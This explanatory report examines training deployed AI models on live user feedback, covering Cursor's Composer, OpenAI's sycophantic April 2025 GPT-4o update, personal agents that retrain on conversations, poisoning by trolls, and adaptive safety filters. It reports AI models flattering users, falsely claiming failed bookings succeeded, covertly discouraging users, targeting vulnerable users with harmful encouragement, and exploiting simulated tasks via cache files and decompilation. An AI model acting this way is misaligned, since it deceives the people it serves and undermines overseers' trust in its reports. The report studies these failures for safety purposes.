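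This is partly right. If Composer's code doesn't run, the user will probably find out within minutes and delete it or complain. That response lowers the reward, and training makes that kind of code less common. A simulated task with incomplete tests might have given the same code full marks.

But this defence failed in both of Cursor's own examples. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call had good reason to be annoyed, but the system discarded the example before that annoyance could affect training. Users could also notice needless questions, yet the reward still favoured asking them. Cursor's staff had to find this second fault through monitoring and correct the reward by hand. Monitoring can also find faults in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes simulated tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one, it recovered part of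 the missing code from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program. Monitoring tools helped the staff find both tricks without any user complaints.

Jackson and colleagues also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but the rewards in both examples had failed to capture what users wanted.

Users also can't report a fault they haven't seen. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose it can write a database query in a short version or a longer, safer one. Users keep the short version 90% of the time and the safer one 88% of the time, because the safer one is tedious to read. In one project in 200, the short version lets an attacker steal data several months later. If a kept edit gets a reward of 1 and a rejected edit gets −1, the short version averages 0.80 and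 the safer one 0.76. Every round of training therefore favours the short version, and an edit that users keep counts as a success even if it leads to an attack months later.

Finally, the users with the strongest objections may leave. If someone switches to another editor after a bad week, Cursor loses that person's future ratings, and the remaining users may be the ones who mind the fault least. Cursor could detect this from a fall in the number of active users, but not from a reward based only on the remaining sessions.

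### Which safeguards Cursor has described

| Safeguard | What Cursor has published about Composer's live training |
|---|---|
| Tests before release | Test suites, including CursorBench, for each new checkpoint |
| Comparison groups | A/B tests of Composer 1.5 |
| Monitoring | Caught the fall in editing |
| Rollback | Not mentioned |
| Gradual release to a growing share of users | Not mentioned |
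| Holdout group on an older checkpoint | Not mentioned |
| Stopping rule | Not mentioned |
| Limit on the size of each update | Not mentioned |

Cursor may well use some of the safeguards it doesn't mention. It can very likely restore an earlier checkpoint, since its technical report describes saving the weights at each step of the main training. But outsiders can't tell what decline would lead Cursor to restore one, or how quickly it would act.

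The missing holdout group matters most for slow changes. Suppose a fault in the reward reduces editing by 2% with each checkpoint. Each checkpoint looks almost the same as the one before, but after 25 of them, or about five days, editing is down by 40%. Restoring the previous checkpoint would recover very little. Keeping a group of users on a fixed checkpoint from the week before would make the decline obvious and give Cursor a version worth restoring.

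Cursor has automatic alarms for errors in production. Heule and Katz report that one goes off if a tool's unexplained errors exceed a fixed limit, and another if expected errors, such as an attempt to open a missing file, rise well above their usual rate for that tool and model. The fixed limit is safer for a model that keeps learning. If Cursor calculates the usual rate from recent data, a slow increase in errors will also raise the second alarm's threshold.

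The size of the updates is harder to judge. Cassano said live training had to take "very large steps". He may have meant that each step needs a lot of data, since Jackson and colleagues say the noisy reward requires large batches. A large batch makes the direction of an update more reliable, but it doesn't limit how far the model moves. Cursor's main training on simulated tasks includes a term that discourages large departures from a reference model, and RLinf's version limits how much one update can change the probabilities. We can't infer from either what limit, if any, Cursor applies to the live updates. Even with a strict limit on each update, the model could move a long way over several weeks.

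### Longer tasks and new owners

The five-hour round depends on users responding quickly. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user only every few hours, or less often. Feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit. Cursor can't collect the outcome of an eight-hour task and train on it within five hours. Cassano said the team was shortening the rounds while it worked out the right training settings and would later have to lengthen them again. Longer rounds would also leave more time to test each checkpoint.

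Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Such a model could learn a company's own coding habits, but fewer people would use it. An A/B test with a hundredth of the users can detect only effects at least ten times as large, so Cursor could miss a small decline at one customer that it would notice across its whole service.

It isn't clear how much of this work continues. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). In September the editor began to offer Grok 4.7, a new model trained for longer on harder tasks, many of which take hours (SpaceXAI, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported on 30 November that Cursor had become Grok Build. Composer 2.5 was still in service that month, but neither its announcement nor the one for Grok 4.7 mentions training on live users.

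## ChatGPT's April 2025 update and user approval as a reward

Unlike Cursor, which infers its reward from what programmers do, OpenAI can ask ChatGPT's users for their opinion, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. In April 2025 OpenAI added those clicks to the reward for a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when they need correcting. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days.

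OpenAI retrained GPT-4o periodically rather than continuously. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two accounts, reports five major updates since May 2024, or roughly one every two or three months. Staff therefore had much longer to examine each version than Cursor has in a five-hour round.

### How OpenAI trained and tested the update

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

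The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, changes to memory and more recent data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the effect. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The company's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

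Changes that seem harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose flattery normally scores 0.20 points less than an honest correction, and each of three changes shifts that difference by 0.08 in flattery's favour. Flattery still scores 0.12 less after any one change, but after all three it scores 0.04 more, and training starts to encourage it.

OpenAI tested the combined model offline on fixed sets of questions, and the results looked good. Its safety tests mostly concerned malicious users. The company's published principles discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it.

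For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and put the few with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

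The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clearly the team warned about this. OpenAI said that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI knew that experienced testers had doubts, but it released HH because of the A/B results. It later called that the wrong decision.

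### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Some users soon complained that it was calling them geniuses, and it told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI also found that the new version could fuel anger and reinforce negative emotions.

Late on Sunday night, the company changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions), which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

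The rollback worked, but the restored version was also sycophantic. Like the managers of a damaged river, OpenAI had a reference condition that was familiar but not necessarily good. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and these included the March version that OpenAI had just restored. In March, company leaders had already received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

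### Why the worse version won the A/B test

The A/B test compared versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of replies, and how people used the product. These measures overlapped with the new training reward, so the test largely checked whether training had raised approval.

Suppose 80% of mistaken users like a reply that agrees with them and 60% like an honest correction. The old version agrees with them 20% of the time and the new version 50%.

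| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with mistaken users | 20% | 50% |
| Approval from those users | 64% | 70% |

The test would correctly show that approval had risen by 6 percentage points. Testing with more users would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice. To find the fault, the team would have to measure something else, such as how often each version corrects a false claim. The Bing bug also looked like a success because the metric did not match the purpose.

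Return visits were also a flawed measure. They had worked as a sign of satisfaction at Bing, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people for a month, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more, but either way, frequent use is poor evidence that the chatbot is helping.

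Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training a model on people's preferences. In its idealised form, the method changes the probability of each reply as follows:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

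Here β measures how strongly training favors responses with higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time before this training, and agreeing gets a reward of 1 while correcting them gets 0.5. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time if β is 2 and 65% of the time if β is 4. If corrections got a higher reward than agreement, the same training would make agreement less common.

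Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from increasing. In this example it is 0.5, which cancels the advantage and leaves agreement at 20%. But a developer who wants to penalise only false agreement must be able to tell when the user is wrong, which is often the hard part.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, offer volunteers an early "alpha" version. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

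OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported the sycophancy tests. OpenAI had scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on live traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The live result is valuable because it measures sycophancy directly rather than user approval. But if the live measure and the training reward share a definition of sycophancy, both will miss any flattery that the definition leaves out.

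The same document describes a router that picks a model for each request and learns continuously from signals such as users' preferences and measured correctness. So OpenAI does use online learning in part of ChatGPT, but the router only decides which model answers.

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's responses to users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also created a new set of tests for emotional reliance.

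In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and reported its own actions. This is good evidence that OpenAI now acts on bad test results. With HH, however, the numbers were good and only the testers were uneasy. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether such unease would be enough to stop a release today.

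OpenAI still had commercial reasons to seek users' approval. In August, its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. But it still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly. Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and that a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

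### Manipulating a few users

OpenAI changed several things at once, so its experience can't show what training on user approval does by itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and used LLMs to play its users and rate its replies.

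The researchers trained the model with a version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Many preference-learning methods need two answers to the same request, but KTO can use a single reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is the feedback chatbot companies usually get. In each round, the researchers collected conversations with the current model, trained it on the ones with especially good or bad ratings, and used the new model in the next round.

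Some of the simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit violence, and rated the model well when they got it. Others asked it to book a trip with a tool that returned an error they couldn't see. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the first group and tell the second that their bookings had gone through. Harmful behaviour also increased in larger models of up to 27 billion weights.

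The researchers then had most users in the therapy-like conversations give responsible advice high ratings. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details about them in the conversation. It gave those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else. This happened even when the details did not say that the users were gullible.

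Even a large majority of sensible users gives little protection against harmful advice. Suppose 98% of users approve only of responsible advice and 2% approve only of harmful encouragement. Giving everyone responsible advice earns 98% approval, but a model that can tell the groups apart can earn 100% by giving each group what it likes. The sensible users' ratings reinforce responsible advice to them, but they don't remove the reward for giving the others harmful encouragement.

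Standard tests often missed the change. The most harmful models scored about the same as the original on many tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the differences disappeared. Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety examples to the training data. Even when these made up 75% of it, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, but they improved the models' scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

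They also had another LLM, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had removed the obvious lies but missed subtler tricks, which remained in the well-rated conversations used for training.

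Another version of the filter used the rejected conversations as bad examples, much as Cursor did with broken tool calls. No version was clearly the best. Software can reliably identify a broken tool call, but an LLM may not notice that a helpful-sounding question is meant to put someone off.

These experiments show what can happen if users reward harmful replies, but not how often real people do so. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they admit that one situation, in which users had good experiences after taking harmful advice, was unrealistic. They did not test with real users because that would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

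However, some of ChatGPT's real users are vulnerable. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An A/B test with 100,000 typical users would include about 70 of them. Even if a new version harmed all 70, the average rating would hardly change.

### Other sources of sycophancy

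People's liking for flattery may not fully explain why models learn to flatter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found a weaker and less consistent preference for agreeable replies than that explanation would suggest. In HH-RLHF, one of the three, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Their preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

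When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, members of the public comparing models in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators from five countries in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two groups were also given different instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes a request and rates the answer, as happens with ChatGPT's thumbs-up button.

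Information about a user can also make a chatbot more sycophantic. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any retraining. This supports OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. It also means that a model can pass tests run without user profiles and still flatter users when given their profiles.

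Some sycophancy starts before any training on preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from different stages of training in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Models trained only to predict text shifted towards a wrong answer when it was endorsed in the prompt, and a professor's opinion influenced them more than an unreliable person's.

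However, those early models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. After further training, every model gave in more often. Removing the thumbs-up reward might therefore reduce one kind of sycophancy but leave another. The further training included more than preference data, so the result doesn't show that approval caused all of the increase.

### Asking for a rating after the outcome

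Another remedy is to ask people for a rating once they know how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. A buyer might need a television with 8K resolution and have to rely on the chatbot to find out which models have it. If the chatbot falsely says that a model does, it can get a good rating right after the conversation, but it gets a bad one if the buyer waits to rate it until after buying the television and finding out that it doesn't.

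Waiting for thousands of real purchases would be slow, so the researchers used an LLM to simulate the buyer's decision, its result and the later rating. The simulated result depended on the product's actual features, so the chatbot could not improve it by making the buyer more optimistic. They trained one model on immediate ratings and another on these hindsight ratings, then tested both with 200 people.

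| | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 if the product lacked the required feature and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on its price. The models' later ratings differed greatly, but an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have shown almost no difference and put the worse model slightly ahead.

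It is much harder to simulate what happens after a chatbot advises someone to leave a job or confront a relative than to check whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues accept that complicated chains of events may need other methods. A company could instead ask real users a week later what happened, but people who have stopped using the product may never answer.

A week's delay would fit OpenAI's schedule of an update every two or three months. A system that retrains every five hours would go through about 34 rounds before the rating arrived, and the rating would apply to a checkpoint that users no longer had.

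## Personal agents that retrain on their own conversations

Some feedback reaches an agent without anyone asking for a rating. If a user replies "shorter, please" to a summary, it was too long, and if a command returns an error, something went wrong. Several research groups now train models on such replies and command output. The approach suits personal agents, which work on one person's files and errands and whose users have little reason to stop and rate every step.

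### From a reply to a correction

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrains the model behind it during use. The user's computer sends each conversation to a server that runs the model. There a second model, the judge, reads what the agent did together with the next message. It scores the agent's work +1 if the message shows that the work succeeded, for example by thanking the agent, −1 if the message asks the agent to redo or correct the work, and 0 if the message is ambiguous or unrelated.

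The judge's instructions count every request for a change as a failure and every successful tool result as a success. Both rules will sometimes produce the wrong score. If a user asks for a formal letter and then decides on a friendly one, the first letter's score drops even though it was what the user had asked for. An agent that deletes the wrong file can get +1 because the command ran without an error. When the user complains later, the complaint counts against whichever reply came just before it.

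A score also can't show which part of a reply was bad. If the next message contains a usable correction, the judge therefore writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system adds the hint to the original request and recalculates how likely the same model would have been to choose each word. The training signal for a word depends on

log(probability with the hint) − log(probability without the hint)

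Suppose a user dislikes bold headings, and the model starts a reply with one 40% of the time. If the hint lowers that to 20%, the difference in log probability is −0.69, and training makes bold headings rarer. If the hint lowers it to 2%, the difference is −3.0, but the system caps it at −1 so that a single hint can't cause a huge change. In a separate experiment on tool use, replies kept growing during training. By the end, half of them were cut off at the length limit without this cap, compared with a fifth when the cap was used.

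The system updates the weights after every 16 training samples. Serving, judging and training run separately, so the user never has to wait. But the published algorithm puts the new weights straight into service, without even the test suites that Cursor runs before each release.

### Three simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested the system on school maths homework, with an LLM playing three users. The student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated these preferences in the first message of a session. The agent passed once its first response suited the user in three consecutive sessions.

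| Method | Sessions needed, three users sharing a model | Sessions needed, one model per user |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Training on scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Training on hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Fixed weights with Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Fixed weights with Cognee, another memory system | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Retraining was clearly faster than keeping notes when users shared a model, but it had practically no advantage when each user had a separate model, which is how many people would imagine a personal agent. The student's preference took 19.2 sessions to learn by retraining and 13.4 with Mem0. These averages come from only five trials, so small differences mean little. Wang and colleagues prefer retraining partly because notes make every prompt longer. But a user can read and delete a note, and the retraining system occupied eight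 graphics processors for a model of only 4 billion weights.

The tests were also easy to pass. Grading counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and a comment counted as friendly if it contained phrases such as "well done!" Neither criterion depended on whether the grading was correct. In one example, the untrained agent just confirmed a correct answer of 189 hours, while the trained one wrote several paragraphs of praise and called the arithmetic brilliant. The simulated teacher wanted warmth, but a real teacher might find this much praise excessive.

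### Learning without a judge

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model the user's actual follow-up and compare the model's word probabilities with and without it. They use neither the judge nor the hint, and they call the method self-distillation because the model serves as its own teacher.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds an explanation, and the user complains. Suppose the model originally gave a comma after "YES" a probability of 60%, but gives it only 5% after reading the complaint. The comma gets a signal of log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. The word "YES" is about as likely as before, so its signal is near zero. Training therefore discourages the explanation but barely changes the answer. If the user had changed the subject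 instead, all the signals would have been small.

Researchers trained several small models on 14,000 real conversations between people and older chatbots. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on every main benchmark; its score for following instructions, for example, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. A 4-billion-parameter model improved on general chat but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and coding questions. When the researchers trained on a random sample of conversations instead of ones chosen because they contained feedback, the larger model's score on the hard questions also fell slightly.

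Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to test personalisation. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred the adapted model to the original more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones. This helps users who change their minds, but it also means that a few hundred messages can undo what the model learned before. They acknowledge that their method can't distinguish good teaching from an attempt to make the model unsafe.

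Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, add a step in which the model reads records of its own attempts at a task and writes down general lessons. They then train it to act as if those lessons were in its prompt. In a box-pushing puzzle whose rules the model had to discover, its success rate rose from 7.5% to 18.2% with the lessons in the prompt and to 21.4% after training. Training on the raw records instead raised it only to 7.8%. In another game, a small model did better with its own lessons than with those of a larger model.

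| | Wang and colleagues | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Dong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | A judge's votes and hints | The user's follow-up | Lessons written by the model |
| Update | Every 16 samples | After a follow-up, or from stored logs | In rounds, on a server |
| Tests | Simulated users | Real chat logs and simulated users | Two small text games |
| Defence against bad teaching | Left to future work | None built in | Not tested |

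Someone could review the written lessons and remove any bad ones before the model trains on them, which the other two methods don't allow. Dong and colleagues use the lessons without reviewing them or selecting the best ones.

### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues would consider it wasteful to freeze such an agent. They define a continual learning problem as one in which the best agents never stop learning. A checkers program that has solved the game can stop, because no update could improve its results. Most deployed agents never reach that point, and their circumstances keep changing because of their own actions, outside events, new goals and unforeseen situations. The agent can learn from its rewards where it is falling short, so it performs worse than it could if it ignores them. As evidence, they cite Lyft's self-updating matching system, which brought in more than $30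 million a year in extra revenue.

The conclusion follows if updating costs nothing. Suppose an agent loses *d* points of performance for each day without an update, and each update costs *c*, which includes testing and the expected harm from a faulty update. With an update every *T* days, the average daily loss is

*dT*/2 + *c*/*T*

The daily loss is smallest when *T* = √(2*c*/*d*). If *c* is zero, the agent should update constantly, as Behdin and colleagues recommend. If *d* is 0.1 and *c* is 5, the best interval is ten days, with a loss of 1 point a day. Updating daily would lose about 5 points a day, and updating monthly about 1.7.

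Nobody has measured *c* for a personal agent, but it is unlikely to be zero. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that models trained on their own output became less safe even when the training data contained nothing openly harmful. It proposes another round of safety training afterwards, which would add to the training each update requires.

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to rewards that can be trusted, and warn that a failing sensor could corrupt the learning. They count clicks and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, which is too generous, since ChatGPT had been rewarded for flattery when people approved of its replies. They accept that periodic retraining can be a form of continual learning, but object mainly that people usually decide when it happens, which limits the agent to what those people know. This is a real drawback for an agent on a distant planet, one of their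 examples, but seems acceptable for an assistant with access to someone's email.

### One user per model

A model that learns from a single person has no comparison group, so the user can't tell whether the agent has improved or this week's work was easier. The user could test this by alternating between the current weights and a saved copy. If one version satisfied the user 80% of the time and the other 75%, the three-standard-error rule used earlier for a chemical plant would require about 1,260 requests per version, or four months at 20 requests a day. If every request produced a training sample, an agent that updated after every 16 samples would have changed its weights about 157 times by then.

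Each update uses very little data. If a user is satisfied 80% of the time, the satisfaction rate in a batch of 16 has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The rate might be 70% in one batch and 90% in the next with no change in the agent, and training would respond to both.

Gradual changes are even harder to notice. On a shared service, a new user may be surprised by an agent that has become too flattering or too ready to act without asking. The only user of a private agent has seen each small change and may have got used to them all. That user's habits can also shift along with the agent's. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% of users who rewarded it. A private model used by one of those people would get all its reward from that person.

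With a saved copy of an earlier version, the software could occasionally show the user an old and a new reply to the same request without revealing which was which. It could also run a fixed set of old requests through each new version and show the results to someone other than the user, but the requests and replies would contain private material. Wang and colleagues warn that a personal model's weights may also hold private information, which makes the model an attractive target for thieves.

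### Tay and the BlenderBot trolls

Pooling users' conversations gives the model more training data, but it also lets strangers influence what it learns. In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages. Many of the worst posts came from users who told Tay to repeat what they had written. This copying required no learning, though people often describe Tay as having learned racism from its users. Microsoft could have prevented it by removing the repeat function.

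Other offensive posts were Tay's own answers to ordinary questions. Tay may have learned these from recent conversations or from the public data Microsoft used to build it. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which source was responsible. Asking the same questions of a copy saved before the release would have helped distinguish between the two sources.

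Meta took more care with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to the public in 2022. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta planned to filter out users who were bad teachers before training on the conversations, and it retrained the bot in large batches instead of continuously. For *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers review a sample of what people wrote to the bot. The crowdworkers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality. About 13% of all the sampled messages were rude or inappropriate.

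Ju and colleagues compared filters for removing wrong labels by training a small model to recognise unsafe messages from labels supplied by users. Half the users were simulated trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The best filter divided the data into parts and checked the labels in each part against a model trained on the others. It discarded everything from users who disagreed with the model too often, then removed the remaining suspicious labels individually.

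| Training method | Error with ordinary trolls | Error with trolls who pass off subtle abuse as safe |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 12% | 28% |

With no trolls, the error was 4%, so the combined filter repaired most of the damage from ordinary trolls. But every filter in the table made things worse when the trolls submitted only subtle abuse and labelled it safe. Removing suspicious users did the most harm in that case, even though nearly everything it removed came from trolls, so a developer who measured only how accurately the filter caught trolls would have missed the harm.

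Meta trained a new version of BlenderBot 3 on the chatbot's public conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports that human evaluators rated the new version above the original, although problems remained.

More recent evidence suggests that a majority of honest users is not enough to protect a shared model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a few hundred malicious feedback examples could lastingly change such a model, even when mixed with honest feedback. Filtering out users whose labels don't fit with everyone else's doesn't help a private model either, because there are no other users to compare with.

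Keeping the weights fixed doesn't remove the danger either. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) tested OpenClaw with several leading models and found that tampering with the agent's memory and other saved files made every model much more likely to take harmful actions.

### Letting only the safety filter learn

A developer can instead freeze the model that does the work and let a separate safety filter learn from use. What the filter learns mainly affects which actions go ahead.

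*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed filter that allows or refuses each action. Users report some of its mistakes, and another LLM turns the reports into general written rules. Where similar cases have different right answers, the system adds narrower rules. For example, colleagues may share routine information with each other but not a client's insurance details.

The system applies a general rule only after enough evidence has supported it. If *s* cases support a rule and *c* contradict it, the system models the rule's accuracy with a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution. It uses the rule only if the distribution's 5th percentile, which the accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding, is at least 0.55. When no case contradicts the rule, this percentile is 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1)).

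| Supporting cases, none against | Lower limit on accuracy | Rule in use? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.76 | Yes |

One contradiction raises the requirement to about seven supporting cases. If no rule applies, the original filter decides alone.

Kim and colleagues tested this on three sets of privacy and safety decisions, using F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that falls when a filter wrongly allows or wrongly refuses an action. The fixed filter scored 0.818 and the adaptive one 0.962. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reported labels at random, the adaptive filter scored 0.917 with the evidence requirement and 0.854 without it. Random errors are easier to handle than a group of people making the same false report, and five matching reports are not many. The tests also simulated only five to ten days of use.

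Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeCoEvo* that retraining a large model for every new safety problem is expensive and may damage its other abilities. Their system leaves the main model alone and instead revises written safety rules, memories and permissions after each task. Less often, it retrains a small guard model that classifies actions as safe or unsafe, penalizing missed dangers more than false alarms. They ran the system on 1,024 tasks, many of which contained deliberate attacks.

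| Safety system | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and fixed guard | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| SHE, an earlier system with adaptive rules | 24.1% | 63.9% |
| Adaptive rules and fixed guard | 18.0% | 75.2% |
| Adaptive rules and retrained guard | 14.0% | 76.1% |

The adaptive system was both safer and more useful, so it didn't become safer by refusing everything. Most of the gain came from the written material, which people can inspect. On 300 separate test tasks, the first round of guard retraining left the rate of unsafe outcomes at 7.7%, and a second round reduced it to 5.7%. The benchmark reported the outcome of every task, which is more feedback than ordinary users could easily provide.

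An adaptive filter can't teach the agent to write better code or grade homework more carefully. It can also learn to allow something it should refuse. Kim and colleagues' system lets developers require more evidence for rules that permit actions than for rules that forbid them, but their tests were too short to show how well this works. If a bad rule gets through, the developer can delete it and return to the original filter, and the agent's model will still be the one that passed its tests before release.

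## Who approves a change to a running system

The system that retrains OpenClaw can deploy new weights after every 16 samples, and nobody approves them first. In an EVOP plant, a committee has to agree before the plant changes its reference condition. As a middle course, regulators of medicines and medical devices have tried approving a set of changes in advance, so that the company can make them without applying again.

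### The design space in drug manufacturing

Before a company can sell a medicine, it has to tell the regulator how the medicine will be made. Traditionally the company then kept the process fixed, because changing it could mean another application. Under the international *ICH guideline Q8 (R2) on pharmaceutical development* (European Medicines Agency, 2017), a company can instead propose a design space, which is the set of material properties and process settings that it has shown to give acceptable quality. Once the regulator approves the design space, the company can adjust the process within it without this counting as a change, but moving outside it does count and normally requires approval.

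Listing a permitted range for each setting is not enough to define a design space. Suppose a company dries a powder, and the percentage of an impurity is 0.01 × (*T* − 40) × *t*, where *T* is the temperature in °C and *t* is the drying time in hours. The impurity must not exceed 1.2%.

| Temperature (°C) | Time (hours) | Impurity |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 70 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 60 | 6 | 1.2% |
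| 70 | 6 | 1.8% |

If the company varies one setting at a time, it will find that 70 °C and 6 hours are each acceptable, but the two together spoil the batch. The company could instead define the space by the rule that (*T* − 40) × *t* must not exceed 120.

The company can do these experiments on small equipment if it justifies applying the results to full-scale production. It doesn't have to find the edge of failure, the point beyond which the product becomes unacceptable, so an approved space may be much smaller than the safe region. An EVOP team could run its cycles inside the approved space without further approval, which is the kind of opportunity Torbeck had hoped for.

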